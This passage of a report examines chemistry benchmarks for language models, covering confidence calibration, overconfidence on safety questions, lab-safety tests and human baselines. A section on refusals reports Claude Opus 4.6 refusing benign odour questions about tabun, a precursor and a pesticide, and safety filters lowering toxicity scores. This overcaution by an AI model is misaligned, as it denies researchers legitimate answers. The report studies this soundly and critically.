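In a later study, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave models 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Human experts rated the same questions for difficulty and for how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. The models were more accurate on questions the experts rated as easier or more predictable, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this difference.

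The scale may also be too coarse. Dai and Wang tested this by asking models for confidence on scales that ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), they compare the scales with a measure called meta-d′. It starts from the share of right answers that got a high rating, H, and the share of wrong answers that did, F. The function Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a position on the standard bell curve, and meta-d′ is the distance between the two positions:

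$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Invented model B gave high confidence ratings (4 or 5) to 78% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, so its meta-d′ is 0.91. Model A gave high ratings to 65% of its answers whether they were right or wrong, so its meta-d′ is 0.

All seven models did worst on the scale from 0 to 5, which is the closest to ChemBench's, and best on the one from 0 to 20. GPT-5.2 scored 1.68 on the shorter scale and 1.92 on the longer one. Dai and Wang set the cut-off for a high rating at 90% or 95% of the way up each scale. On the shorter scale, only a 5 is above either cut-off, so a 4 counts as low confidence, which may explain part of the gap. Since 1.68 is still far from 0, the coarse scale probably made the ChemBench ratings slightly less informative but is unlikely to have removed a good signal entirely.

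### What does a 4 mean?

The ChemBench ratings are ordinal, so a 4 means more confidence than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5.

Any figure for overconfidence therefore needs a conversion rule. As before, one can divide the rating r by 5 or stretch the scale from 0% to 100%:

$$p = \frac{r}{5} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = \frac{r-1}{4}$$

Dai and Wang use the stretching rule to compare their scales. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of whether models can tell who wrote a text, also rescales stated confidence to a range of 0 to 1 before subtracting accuracy.

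An average confidence rating of 3.7 becomes 74% if it is divided by 5, but 67.5% if the 1–5 scale is stretched to run from 0% to 100%. The choice of conversion can therefore change whether a model with that average appears overconfident.

| Accuracy | Verdict with r/5 | Verdict with (r − 1)/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | overconfident by 14 points | overconfident by 7.5 points |
| 70% | overconfident by 4 points | underconfident by 2.5 points |

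Both columns use the same ratings and answers. At 60% accuracy, the size of the miscalibration depends on the rule. At 70%, the model is overconfident under one rule and underconfident under another.

Any plot with a line for perfect calibration has the same problem, because someone has to decide where to put the line. Hu and colleagues drew one and found that their other model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, was underconfident at low ratings. But their questions were multiple-choice, and a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. A model that rated its guesses 1 would look underconfident under either rule, even though 1 is the correct rating for a guess.

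Human ratings have the same problem. The table below shows the experiment-prediction study's results without extra background information. The last two columns show what the two rules give.

| | Average rating | Accuracy | Overconfidence, r/5 | Overconfidence, (r − 1)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.42 | 25% | 63 points | 60 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.32 | 23% | 43 points | 35 points |
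| Human experts | 2.98 | 20% | 39 points | 29 points |

By these figures the experts were badly overconfident, and not much better than Claude Opus 4.5. Yet their accuracy rose clearly with their confidence. Sehwag and colleagues call the experts strongly calibrated, by which they mean what this report calls discrimination. It is also doubtful that the experts meant the probabilities that either rule assigns to their ratings. They chose from phrases such as "Somewhat confident in your answer", and someone who picks the middle of such a scale may not be claiming an even chance of being right.

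A third approach, isotonic calibration, is to learn the conversion from data. One finds how often the model was right at each rating on a separate set of questions and uses those accuracies as the probabilities, while ensuring that a higher rating never gets a lower probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applied this method to four models that stated their confidence in classes. With the midpoint of each class as the probability, the expected calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.27. After the conversion it was between 0.005 and 0.032, so nearly all of the measured miscalibration came from the assumed midpoints.

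Converting the ratings did not make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC had been between 0.53 and 0.60, and a conversion that keeps the ratings in order cannot raise it. For the same reason, the flat lines on ChemBench are a more reliable result than any estimate of overconfidence.

A conversion from stated confidence to accuracy has to be learned separately for each model, because models use the same scale very differently. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models for a confidence between 0 and 1 on questions about satellite images. Gemini 3 Flash gave at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs, and 84.9% of those runs were right. Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 0.9 in 1.9% of its runs, and all of those were right. When it gave less than 0.7, it was still right 79% of the time. A 4 on ChemBench likewise has to be interpreted separately for each model.

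It may also have to be specific to the task. In *VIALS* (2026), a test of interpreting visual material from the life sciences, models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For several models, answers rated 4 or 5 were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but even the best model was right on only 30% of its highly rated answers. A chemist who had learned from easier questions that a 4 usually means a right answer would trust far too many of these.

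### Rating a question before or after answering it

ChemBench asked models about their ability to answer a question correctly, which is different from asking whether a finished answer is correct. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses both kinds of prompt. One tells the model not to answer and asks it to rate its ability to produce the right answer from 0 to 100. The other lets the model answer and then asks how confident it is in that answer.

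A confidence rating given before answering reflects how the question looks, while one given afterwards can also reflect how the work went. For example, someone who sees the string for meta-xylene may expect counting its NMR signals to be easy because the molecule is small. While working it out, they may notice that they are unsure which ring hydrogens mirror each other.

Kale measured the confidence of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the five downloadable models before and after they answered questions of fact, logic and mathematics. Ratings given beforehand had average AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on the subject and on whether the models were downloadable. Ratings of finished answers were better in nearly all cases, but usually only slightly. The largest gains were in mathematics, where reaching an answer takes more work.

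None of those questions were about chemistry. If the pattern carries over, ChemBench somewhat understated how well its models could have judged their finished answers, mostly on questions that need calculation or reasoning. The effect would be smaller for questions about hazard labels, which a model either remembers or does not. A model can still rate its finished wrong answers almost as highly as its right ones. In the water engineering test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gave its finished answers an average rating of 4.64 when they were right and 4.15 when they were wrong.

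The distinction is also less clear for models trained to reason in writing before they respond, because they can work out the answer first, even when prompted only to say whether they could.

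## Was overconfidence worst on chemical safety and toxicity?

The figures in *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation* don't establish that the models were most overconfident on safety and toxicity. Both of the paper's examples of misleading confidence come from chemical safety, but one covers only seven questions, and in the other the model's ratings were low. Jablonka said confident errors stood out on questions about molecular structure.

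### GPT-4 on seven safety questions

GPT-4 answered seven questions about the safety profile of compounds. It got one right and gave that question a rating of 1.0, the lowest on the scale. It got six wrong and gave those an average of 4.0. Its mean rating was therefore

$$\frac{1 \times 1.0 + 6 \times 4.0}{7} = \frac{25}{7} \approx 3.57$$

and its accuracy was 1 in 7, or 14%. Dividing the rating by 5 gives a confidence of 71% and an overconfidence of 57 percentage points. Stretching the scale from 0% to 100% gives a confidence of 64% and an overconfidence of 50 points. GPT-4 was badly overconfident on these seven questions under either rule.

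It is much harder to say how overconfident GPT-4 was on safety questions in general. If the seven questions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from less than 1% to 58%. Even 58% is below both estimates of its confidence, so some overconfidence is likely. But the gap could be anywhere from 6 to 70 percentage points, even ignoring any uncertainty in the mean rating.

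Other results suggest that the seven questions were unusually hard, or that GPT-4 was unlucky. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on risks from advanced AI, gives accuracy on all 675 of ChemBench's multiple-choice questions about toxicity and safety. It does not include GPT-4, but the newer GPT-4o got 43.7% right. A model with that accuracy would get at most one of seven questions right about 12% of the time. If GPT-4 had the same accuracy and kept its mean rating of 3.57, its overconfidence would be 21 or 28 points, depending on the conversion rule, which is less than half the estimate from the seven questions.

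Oddly, the one right answer in the example had the lowest possible rating, but a single right answer can't show that right answers tend to get lower ratings. If ratings were unrelated to correctness, the right answer would still get the lowest of the seven ratings at least one time in seven, or 14%. Researchers usually want a probability below 5% before they rule out chance, which no set of ratings could reach with only one right answer among seven.

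The AUROC is just as sensitive to a single question. If GPT-4 rated each of the six wrong answers 4, its AUROC is 0, because the right answer ranks below every wrong one. An eighth question that it rated 5 and got right would raise the AUROC to 0.50, which is chance level.

Showing that overconfidence was worst on safety would also require the same figures for other topics. With seven questions per topic, the standard error of a difference in accuracy between two topics can be as high as 27 percentage points. ChemBench has enough questions for a much better comparison. A model's accuracy on all 675 safety questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

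### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hazard pictograms

On questions about GHS pictograms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave low confidence ratings, averaging 2.0 when it was right and 1.83 when it was wrong. Depending on the conversion method, 2.0 is equivalent to 40% or 25%, and 1.83 to 37% or 21%.

Whether that is too high depends on how many of the questions Claude got right. If it got 30% right, it would be overconfident by 8 points under the first rule and underconfident by 8 under the second. Either gap would be much smaller than GPT-4's overconfidence of 50 points or more.

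The problem with Claude's ratings is that they are nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The averages differ by 0.17, about a sixth of one step on the scale, so a chemist could not use the ratings to pick out the wrong answers. Even that small difference may be noise. Whole-number ratings for as few as six wrong answers could average 1.83, for example one 1 and five 2s. In that case, raising one rating by a single step would have brought the average to 2.0 and removed the gap.

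A student who saw a confidence rating of 2 next to every set of pictograms would have good reason to look them all up. Checking the correct answers would take extra time, but it is a safe habit with hazard labels. Six wrong answers with an average rating of 4 would encourage the same student to skip the check.

### Jablonka's remark about structures

Körner's report of confident errors on NMR spectra is based on a remark by Jablonka, who called such errors "particularly noticeable with questions on the interpretation of chemical structures". The chemists hesitated more often and doubted their own conclusions on these questions.

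Jablonka gave no ratings by topic, so the remark is an informed impression from someone who had worked with the results, but it is still evidence against the idea that safety stood out. NMR questions belong to analytical chemistry, the other topic on which the models scored poorly. o1-preview's accuracy on NMR signal questions was 22%. A model with that accuracy would be overconfident by 53 or 58 points if it rated its confidence at 4 on every such question. GPT-4 was overconfident by 50 or 57 points on the seven safety questions.

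In one of the tests that Michael and colleagues ran, models became more overconfident as the questions got harder. So if a model were more overconfident on toxicity than on general chemistry, the reason might be that the toxicity questions were harder for it, rather than their subject. A fair test would compare safety questions with others that the model answers correctly about equally often.

### Why safety questions are hard

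Many safety questions ask for facts found mainly in specialised databases, though chemists can guess some hazards from a molecule's structure. A compound that reacts violently with water, for instance, is likely to corrode skin. But a small change in structure can greatly change the hazard. Methanol carries the skull and crossbones and health hazard symbols, while ethanol, which has only one more carbon, usually carries neither. An acceptable daily intake is even harder to guess, because regulators set it from toxicity studies and then apply a safety margin.

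*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports how accurately models up to mid-2025 answered these questions, but the models did not state their confidence in this test. The table shows some of the accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy on ChemBench toxicity and safety |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 47.7% |
| o4-mini | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 45.8% |
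| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 30.0% |

The best of the 21 models and settings got fewer than half the questions right, and the worst was only 18 points behind. The largest Llama 3.1 has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only 7 points higher. This small gain fits the idea that many of the facts are rare in ordinary text, since a larger model can't recall a figure that wasn't in its training data.

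Reasoning at length had mixed effects. It raised the score of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters from 38.4% to 44.9%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with reasoning. Perhaps reasoning helps a model infer a hazard from a reactive group in the molecule, but it can't derive a number set by a regulator. Strict scoring probably lowers every model's score too.

At these accuracies, a well-calibrated model would be unsure of most of its answers. A model with 45% accuracy that rated its confidence 4 on every safety question would be overconfident by 30 or 35 percentage points. A rating of 2 or 3 would better match its accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings for pictograms were in roughly that range.

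### How refusals affect the scores

Some safety questions also resemble requests that AI companies train their models to decline. A question about the hazards of a nerve agent might come from a toxicologist, an emergency planner or someone with bad intentions, and a safety filter may block it no matter who asks. The model then scores zero on that question, even if it would have answered correctly.

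*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about smell. One task asked whether each of 175 compounds has an odour. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer for the nerve agent tabun. It also refused a question about a chemical weapons precursor when the prompt named the compound, but answered correctly when given only its SMILES string. At its highest setting, it also refused a question about a pesticide. Claude Opus 4.5 and the models from other developers refused none of these questions.

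Makri and colleagues compare this with ChemBench, where they say safety filters also lowered scores on toxicity questions, but they don't say by how much. In their own test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost two correct answers to refusals at its highest setting, or about 1 percentage point on the task. If refusals were similarly rare on ChemBench, they would explain very little of why models got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Refusals would lower scores more on a benchmark with many questions about chemical weapons.

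Refusals can also distort a measure of overconfidence. Suppose a model rates its confidence as 4 on each of 100 safety questions, refuses to answer 10 of them and gets 45 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy is 45% if refusals count as errors and 50% if they are excluded. If a 4 means 80% confidence, its overconfidence is 35 points in the first case and 30 in the second. The extra 5 points come from questions on which the model gave no answer that could mislead anyone.

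This could easily happen on ChemBench, where a model may have the information, rate its ability to answer as 5 and then refuse to answer. Analysts should report these refusals separately from confident wrong answers.

A refusal can also be an admission of ignorance. On 28 questions about which smell receptors a molecule activates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it could not determine the answer. Makri and colleagues call this honest but note that it lowered the model's score, which was 38.2% on that task, compared with 51.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A user would probably prefer that reply to a confident guess, but a score based only on right answers gives it no more credit than a wrong guess.

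### Who could be harmed by a confident wrong answer?

A trained chemist can catch a wrong answer about a hazard by checking the bottle's label or the supplier's safety data sheet, and colleagues may also notice the mistake. Students and members of the public often lack the knowledge to judge an answer about a chemical, and they may not know where else to look.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a case that doctors published in August 2025. A 60-year-old man developed bromism, a syndrome caused by long exposure to bromide, after eating sodium bromide he had bought online. According to Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, the man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide could replace it. He used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, then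 arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

The doctors never obtained his chat logs, so we don't know how confidently the model answered or whether it warned him. Bromide does replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, and he may have applied a correct statement to the wrong purpose. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, but he was more worried about what their answers left out.

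Most people judge a chatbot's confidence from its wording, not by asking it for a rating from 1 to 5. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often confidently worded answers are wrong. On a test of general knowledge in several languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's rate would probably be higher on chemical safety, because the model got fewer than half of ChemBench's safety questions right.

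The harm also depends on the kind of mistake. In the invented methanol question, adding a gas cylinder to the label may cause a little confusion, but leaving off the skull and crossbones may lead someone to drink or inhale a poison. Standard measures of overconfidence count both mistakes equally if they are made with the same confidence.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) has a measure that takes this into account. It tested 34 models on 200 medical questions and counted a response as "dangerous overconfidence" if it met these conditions:

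- the answer was wrong,
- the chosen option was one labelled high-risk or unsafe, and
- the model's confidence was at least 80%.

A similar count for chemical safety would distinguish an unnecessary symbol from a missing poison warning. It would need confidence as percentages, because GPT-4's average rating on its six wrong answers was 4, which reaches 80% under one conversion rule but not the other. The clinical study also tried other thresholds. A lower threshold included more answers, but the study's main conclusion about what reduced dangerous errors stayed the same.

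### LabSafety Bench and the limits of looking things up

Later benchmarks have moved from facts about single substances to situations in which people handle them. Zhou and colleagues published LabSafety Bench in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with an image, and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The scenarios yield 3,128 open-ended tasks in which a model has to identify hazards or predict the consequences of an action.

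In one scenario, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gas in a fume hood, a ventilated cabinet with a sliding front window. The window is open 18 inches, and cardboard boxes stand nearby. One model's answer for the most common hazard was a chemical spill and an obstructed escape route. The boxes do obstruct the route, but the answer left out the toxic gas, an omission that is harder to notice because the answer sounds thorough.

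*Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the paper, reports that models did better on the multiple-choice questions than on the scenarios, and that none did well enough on the scenarios to be trusted in a laboratory. It also criticizes the paper for including some models that were already out of date when it appeared. The journal received the manuscript in May 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

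The commentary focuses more on Zhou and colleagues' finding that most of the models became less accurate when given access to safety documents from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the World Health Organization. The researchers used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of texts for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt.

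Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that correct passages can distract a model from details in the scenario. In the fume hood example, an accurate and relevant passage about keeping exits clear might draw the model's attention to the boxes and away from the gas. The commentary suggests letting the model answer first, then retrieving the documents and making the model reconcile its answer with them.

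Literature search probably failed on ChemBench because it looked in the wrong sources, but Zhou and colleagues got worse results even when they searched authoritative texts on the right subject. Databases may still be useful for questions about hazard statements, because these have one recorded answer and finding the right entry is most of the task. Answering a question about a scenario requires working out which of many details matter.

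The choice of passages probably matters too. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, curated evidence reduced dangerous overconfidence more than any other condition tested. People have already chosen curated evidence for its relevance to the question, while an automatic search may return a page of general advice. That study covered medicine, so it only suggests that curation would also help in a laboratory.

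The LabSafety Bench results in the commentary cover accuracy but not stated confidence, so they don't show whether the models became more confident as the documents made them less accurate. This would be worth testing, because a model that has just read an official safety manual might give higher confidence ratings to answers that the manual made worse.

### LABSHIELD and underestimated danger

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that might one day direct laboratory robots. The benchmark has 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists supply the model with images of each scene. The model answers 1,439 multiple-choice questions, then completes a semi-open test where it must name the unsafe features of the scene, explain the hazards and write a safe plan. In the most dangerous situations, the right response is to stop and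 alert someone, or to refuse the task.

The 26 models with listed scores averaged 70.8% on the multiple-choice questions and 38.8% on the semi-open test, a drop of 32.0 percentage points, or 45% in relative terms. Scores for people with relevant training fell by less than 5 points, from 92.0% to 87.3%.

The two scores measure slightly different things. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, while the semi-open score averages ten measures. Several of these compare a model's list of hazards with one made by human annotators, so a model can lose points for listing a real hazard that the annotators left out. The average drop also includes two models that scored almost nothing on their plans, perhaps because they failed to produce plans in a usable form. Without those two models, the average drop is about 30 points.

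Still, choosing a hazard from a list is easier than spotting it in a room. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both got 73.2% of the multiple-choice questions right, but scored 41.7% and 51.2% on the semi-open ones. Most of ChemBench's safety questions are also multiple-choice, so a model's score on them may overstate how well it would notice the same hazards unprompted.

Sun and colleagues recorded how often a model rated a high-risk situation as less dangerous than it was, but they did not measure stated confidence.

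| | Multiple choice | Semi-open score | High-risk situations underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained humans | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 45.7% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest multiple-choice score of all the models but underestimated the risk in nearly half of the high-risk situations. The percentages are consistent with about 70 such situations, so a difference of ten percentage points between two models could be due to chance. The gap between any of these models and the trained humans is too large to be explained that way.

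A model can underestimate a danger without being overconfident in its answer. It might rate a leaking bottle as low-risk but report low confidence if prompted. That report would come too late for a robot that acts on the first assessment, unless someone had built the system to request a confidence estimate and stop when it was low.

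## How much can a comparison with 19 chemists show?

The comparison is good evidence that the best models of 2024 outscored a small group of mostly early-career chemists on these questions. It is weaker evidence about chemists in general, because the choice of volunteers, questions and conditions all affected the scores. It can't show whether chemists judge their own answers better than models do, because that would require confidence ratings from both.

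### Who took part

Jablonka explains in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that his team invited colleagues, who were easy to reach because the team worked in a chemistry department. All 19 participants were volunteers. An independent summary of the journal paper lists 13 doctoral students with master's degrees, two researchers past their first postdoctoral post, and one person with a bachelor's degree, but does not account for the other three. The team excluded anyone with less than two years of experience in chemistry.

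Körner calls the participants "experienced experts", while Jablonka calls them "the chemistry PhD students in our study". Jablonka's description fits the list better. Doctoral students know their thesis topics well, but some may not have thought about other parts of the undergraduate syllabus for years. A professor who teaches general chemistry every autumn might do better on the textbook questions, and a safety officer who labels chemicals would probably do better on the pictograms.

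The volunteers' effort is also hard to judge. The website's leaderboard may have motivated some of them, but a busy doctoral student has little reason to spend ten minutes on one question about point groups. Low effort would favour the models, though it probably lowered the chemists' average score more than their best score, since someone who clicked through the questions is unlikely to have come first.

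Researchers can check for this. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people and models answer questions about images and mixed eight attention checks into the online test. They excluded anyone who failed more than two, and 84 of the 100 people they kept passed all eight. In a follow-up with 34 people, they dropped one for clicking through.

### Search engines, ChemDraw and drawings

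On some questions, the chemists could use web search and ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules. They could not ask a language model or another person. Among the models, only the two agents that the team tested separately had outside help.

These rules favoured the chemists, perhaps by a lot on some questions. ChemDraw can predict an NMR spectrum from a drawing, so a chemist who used it to count signals would have had little more to do. A web search can find a substance's hazard statements in minutes. The size of the advantage depends on how many questions allowed tools and how much effort the volunteers put into using them.

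The chemists also benefited from seeing drawings instead of SMILES strings, most of all on questions about symmetry, but measuring that benefit would require testing people on both formats.

Kang and colleagues measured, in their own field, how much presentation can affect people's accuracy. Each of their 960 questions was about an image and had two possible answers, and people answered under four conditions. In the hardest, they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Accuracy was 66.9% in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest, and the gap was 24 percentage points on one of the ten sets of questions. Of 20 models, 13 beat people in the hardest condition, but only 6 beat people in the easiest.

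The result shows that the same models can rank above or below people depending on a detail that many benchmark papers leave out. The 24-point figure is not an estimate for ChemBench, because glimpsing a photograph is quite different from reading a SMILES string.

Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring. ChemBench did that, but no way of presenting a molecule is obviously neutral. Giving chemists SMILES would mostly test whether they can read a notation they seldom use, while drawings would help some models and hurt others. In Peking University's tests of chemistry questions with and without images, the images helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but tended to distract models that were weaker at reasoning, such as GPT-4o.

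Letting chemists and the model each work in their usual format suits a test of who gives better answers in practice. It is less suited to testing who understands molecular structure better, because a chemist looking at a drawing can skip a step that the model has to perform.

### Specialists outside their field

A chemist's score on a broad test depends heavily on how many of the questions are in their field. The best example is *ChemExplain*, whose questions show a molecule or a reaction and ask which structural feature best explains an observed effect. Eight chemists (five faculty members and three doctoral or postdoctoral researchers) answered 600 of these questions. They averaged 73.3%, and the best scored 80.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7%, so its overall accuracy was like that of a fairly good chemist.

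One of the eight, a faculty member with more than 15 years in organic and medicinal chemistry, marked which questions were outside his main research area. He and the model look very different when the questions are split this way.

| | Questions | Chemist | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside his field | 340 | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Outside his field | 260 | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All | 600 | 71.7% | 76.7% |

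He marked the questions while answering them, so he may have been more likely to mark a question as outside his field when he found it hard, which would exaggerate the split. But GPT-5.4 did better on the questions outside his field than on those within it, so the outside questions were not simply harder.

ChemBench covers nine topics, from industrial processes to toxicology, so most volunteers must have answered mainly outside their specialities. This favours the models if the comparison is used to judge how much chemists know. The comparison is fair for deciding whether a student should ask a model or the only chemist available, but most departments have more than one chemist, and a student with a question about NMR can ask the person who runs the spectrometer.

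Chemists can also pool their answers. On 99.7% of the *ChemExplain* questions, the correct answer was the most popular of the four choices among the eight chemists. A vote would therefore have beaten GPT-5.4 by 23 points, even though the average chemist scored below it. Voting works when people make different mistakes. When two or three of the eight got a question wrong, they chose different wrong answers 78% of the time.

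The ChemBench volunteers got far fewer questions right, so a vote might have raised their score by much less, since voting helps little when nearly everyone is guessing. Still, a model that outscores every chemist in a group can score lower than the group's vote.

Questions that test recall of regulations also favour the models. The extreme case is the German chemical sales exam, on which the chemists scored 3%. But unless there were a great many such questions, they could explain only part of the overall lead. Suppose that o1-preview got 151 of the 236 questions in ChemBench-Mini right (64%) and the best chemist got 76 right (32%). Suppose also that 20 of the questions came from the exam, and that the model got 14 of those right and the chemist got one. Without those 20 questions, the scores would be 63% and 35%, and the model would still have 1.8 times as many right answers as the chemist.

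### Could the gap be luck?

Anyone who takes a test can be lucky or unlucky in the questions. If a person would get a share p of such questions right in the long run, a score on n of them has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 50% on 236 questions has a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points either way. Two test-takers who score 50% and 54% may therefore be equally good.

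A twofold gap is far too large for this kind of luck to explain. If the model scores 64% and the chemist 32%, as assumed above, each score has a margin of about 6 points, so the model's range is 58% to 70% and the chemist's is 26% to 38%. If the two sets of errors are independent, the gap is 32 points with a margin of 8.5, and the model is between 1.6 and 2.5 times as accurate as the chemist.

The model and the chemist answered the same questions, so their errors are probably related. If they tended to miss the same questions, the margin of error on the gap would be smaller than 8.5 points. In the worst case, where the model missed every question the chemist got right, the margin would still be only 12 points.

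Comparisons within a single topic are much less reliable. If the 236 questions were divided evenly among nine topics, each topic would have about 26, and a single test-taker's score would have a margin of error of 19 points at 50% accuracy. Recruiting more chemists would not fully solve this, because they would all answer the same 26 questions. Showing that models beat chemists at inorganic chemistry, for example, would take either a very large gap or more questions.

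The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the chemistry that matters, but the team chose the 236 questions to balance topics and skills. A different team would have chosen other questions, and a margin of error doesn't account for how that could change the results.

### What "the best chemist" means

The best chemist was the best of 19, which affects the comparison in two ways.

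The top score in any group is partly due to luck. If all 19 chemists had the same true accuracy of 30%, the highest score among them would still average about 35% or 36%. This effect raises the best chemist's score by a few points, which makes the model's lead look slightly smaller than it is. The model's score gets a similar boost, because o1-preview was also the best of a group.

The other effect goes the opposite way and is probably larger. The best chemist in a bigger group would usually be more accurate. Suppose chemists' true accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, a figure chosen only for illustration. The best of 19 would be about 15 points above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 26 points above it. If the best of 19 scored 32%, the best of 1,000 might score around 43%, still well below 64%.

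That calculation assumes that the other 981 chemists would resemble the 19 volunteers. Senior specialists and professional exam writers would not, and the study does not estimate how well they would do.

### Why have a human baseline at all?

Jablonka explains that, despite these reservations, the team needed the chemists' scores to tell a good result from a bad one. The scores also helped expose weak questions, such as those from the exam on chemical sales.

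Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with people and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kang and colleagues found human scores in fewer than half of the 101 papers they audited, and 28 papers gave a human score without reporting how many people it was based on. By these standards, a study with 19 chemists and a purpose-built website did better than most.

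McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published a more demanding standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August, three months after the ChemBench paper. It sets out what AI companies should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers how well a company reports a test, so a poor test can meet the standard if the report describes it fully. Its criteria for human baselines apply just as well to academic benchmarks, although it was not written for them.

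| STREAM asks for | ChemBench |
|---|---|
| Number of people and their qualifications | 19 chemists, mostly doctoral students |
| How they were recruited, and any likely bias | Colleagues of the team, invited as volunteers |
| Differences between the human test and the AI test | Drawings for people, SMILES for models |
| Resources available | Web search and ChemDraw on some questions, but no language models |

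STREAM also recommends reporting the uncertainty in the human scores, how long people had, how long they typically spent on a question, and how the testers motivated them. Neither Körner nor Jablonka covers these points, which short popular accounts usually omit. McCaslin and colleagues' warning about recruitment fits ChemBench closely, because their example is experts who all come from a single research group.

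An invented example in the standard shows the level of effort intended. Fifteen experts get eight hours for the test and earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for scores above 60%, 70% and 80%. Afterwards, the experts rate how hard they tried. McCaslin and colleagues worry that people who lack time, tools or a reason to try will set an artificially low baseline, making a model look more dangerous than it is. On ChemBench, the same fault would make the models look better at chemistry than they are.

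AI companies do not fully meet the standard either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' spring 2025 reports with STREAM and found noticeable gaps. The whole industry was weak at giving sample questions and describing test conditions in detail.

### What did the analytical questions measure?

Even with a perfect group of chemists, the comparison could only show who is better at the questions asked. In *QCBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that ChemBench's analytical chemistry questions mostly involve working out the number of hydrogen atoms from NMR spectra. They call such tasks "predictive" rather than quantitative, because the solver counts without needing a formula or a chain of calculations.

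Their description is slightly off, since the ChemBench task gives the structure and asks for the number of signals, but the objection still stands. Analytical chemists work out concentrations from titrations, fit calibration curves and estimate the smallest amount an instrument can detect. Someone could be excellent at all of that and slow at spotting symmetry, or the other way round. A low score in ChemBench's "analytical chemistry" is therefore mainly evidence about one narrow skill, the one for which a drawing helps people most.

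Xie and colleagues still credit ChemBench with at least some quantitative questions in analytical, inorganic, physical and polymer chemistry, and they drew 250 of their own 350 problems from it and four other benchmarks. Their set is also unbalanced, with 187 problems in physical chemistry and only 25 in analytical chemistry. Questions labelled "predictive" can be hard, since o1-preview got barely a fifth of the signal counts right.

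### A closer contest with undergraduates

A later test with more people had a very different result. Nearly 100 faculty members and students at Peking University built SUPERChem, a set of 500 questions that require several steps of reasoning. They took some questions from unpublished exams and adapted others from research papers, so that models could not rely on memorized answers. The human baseline came from 174 undergraduates. Second-year chemistry students, working without books, got 40.3% right, while GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 38.5%.

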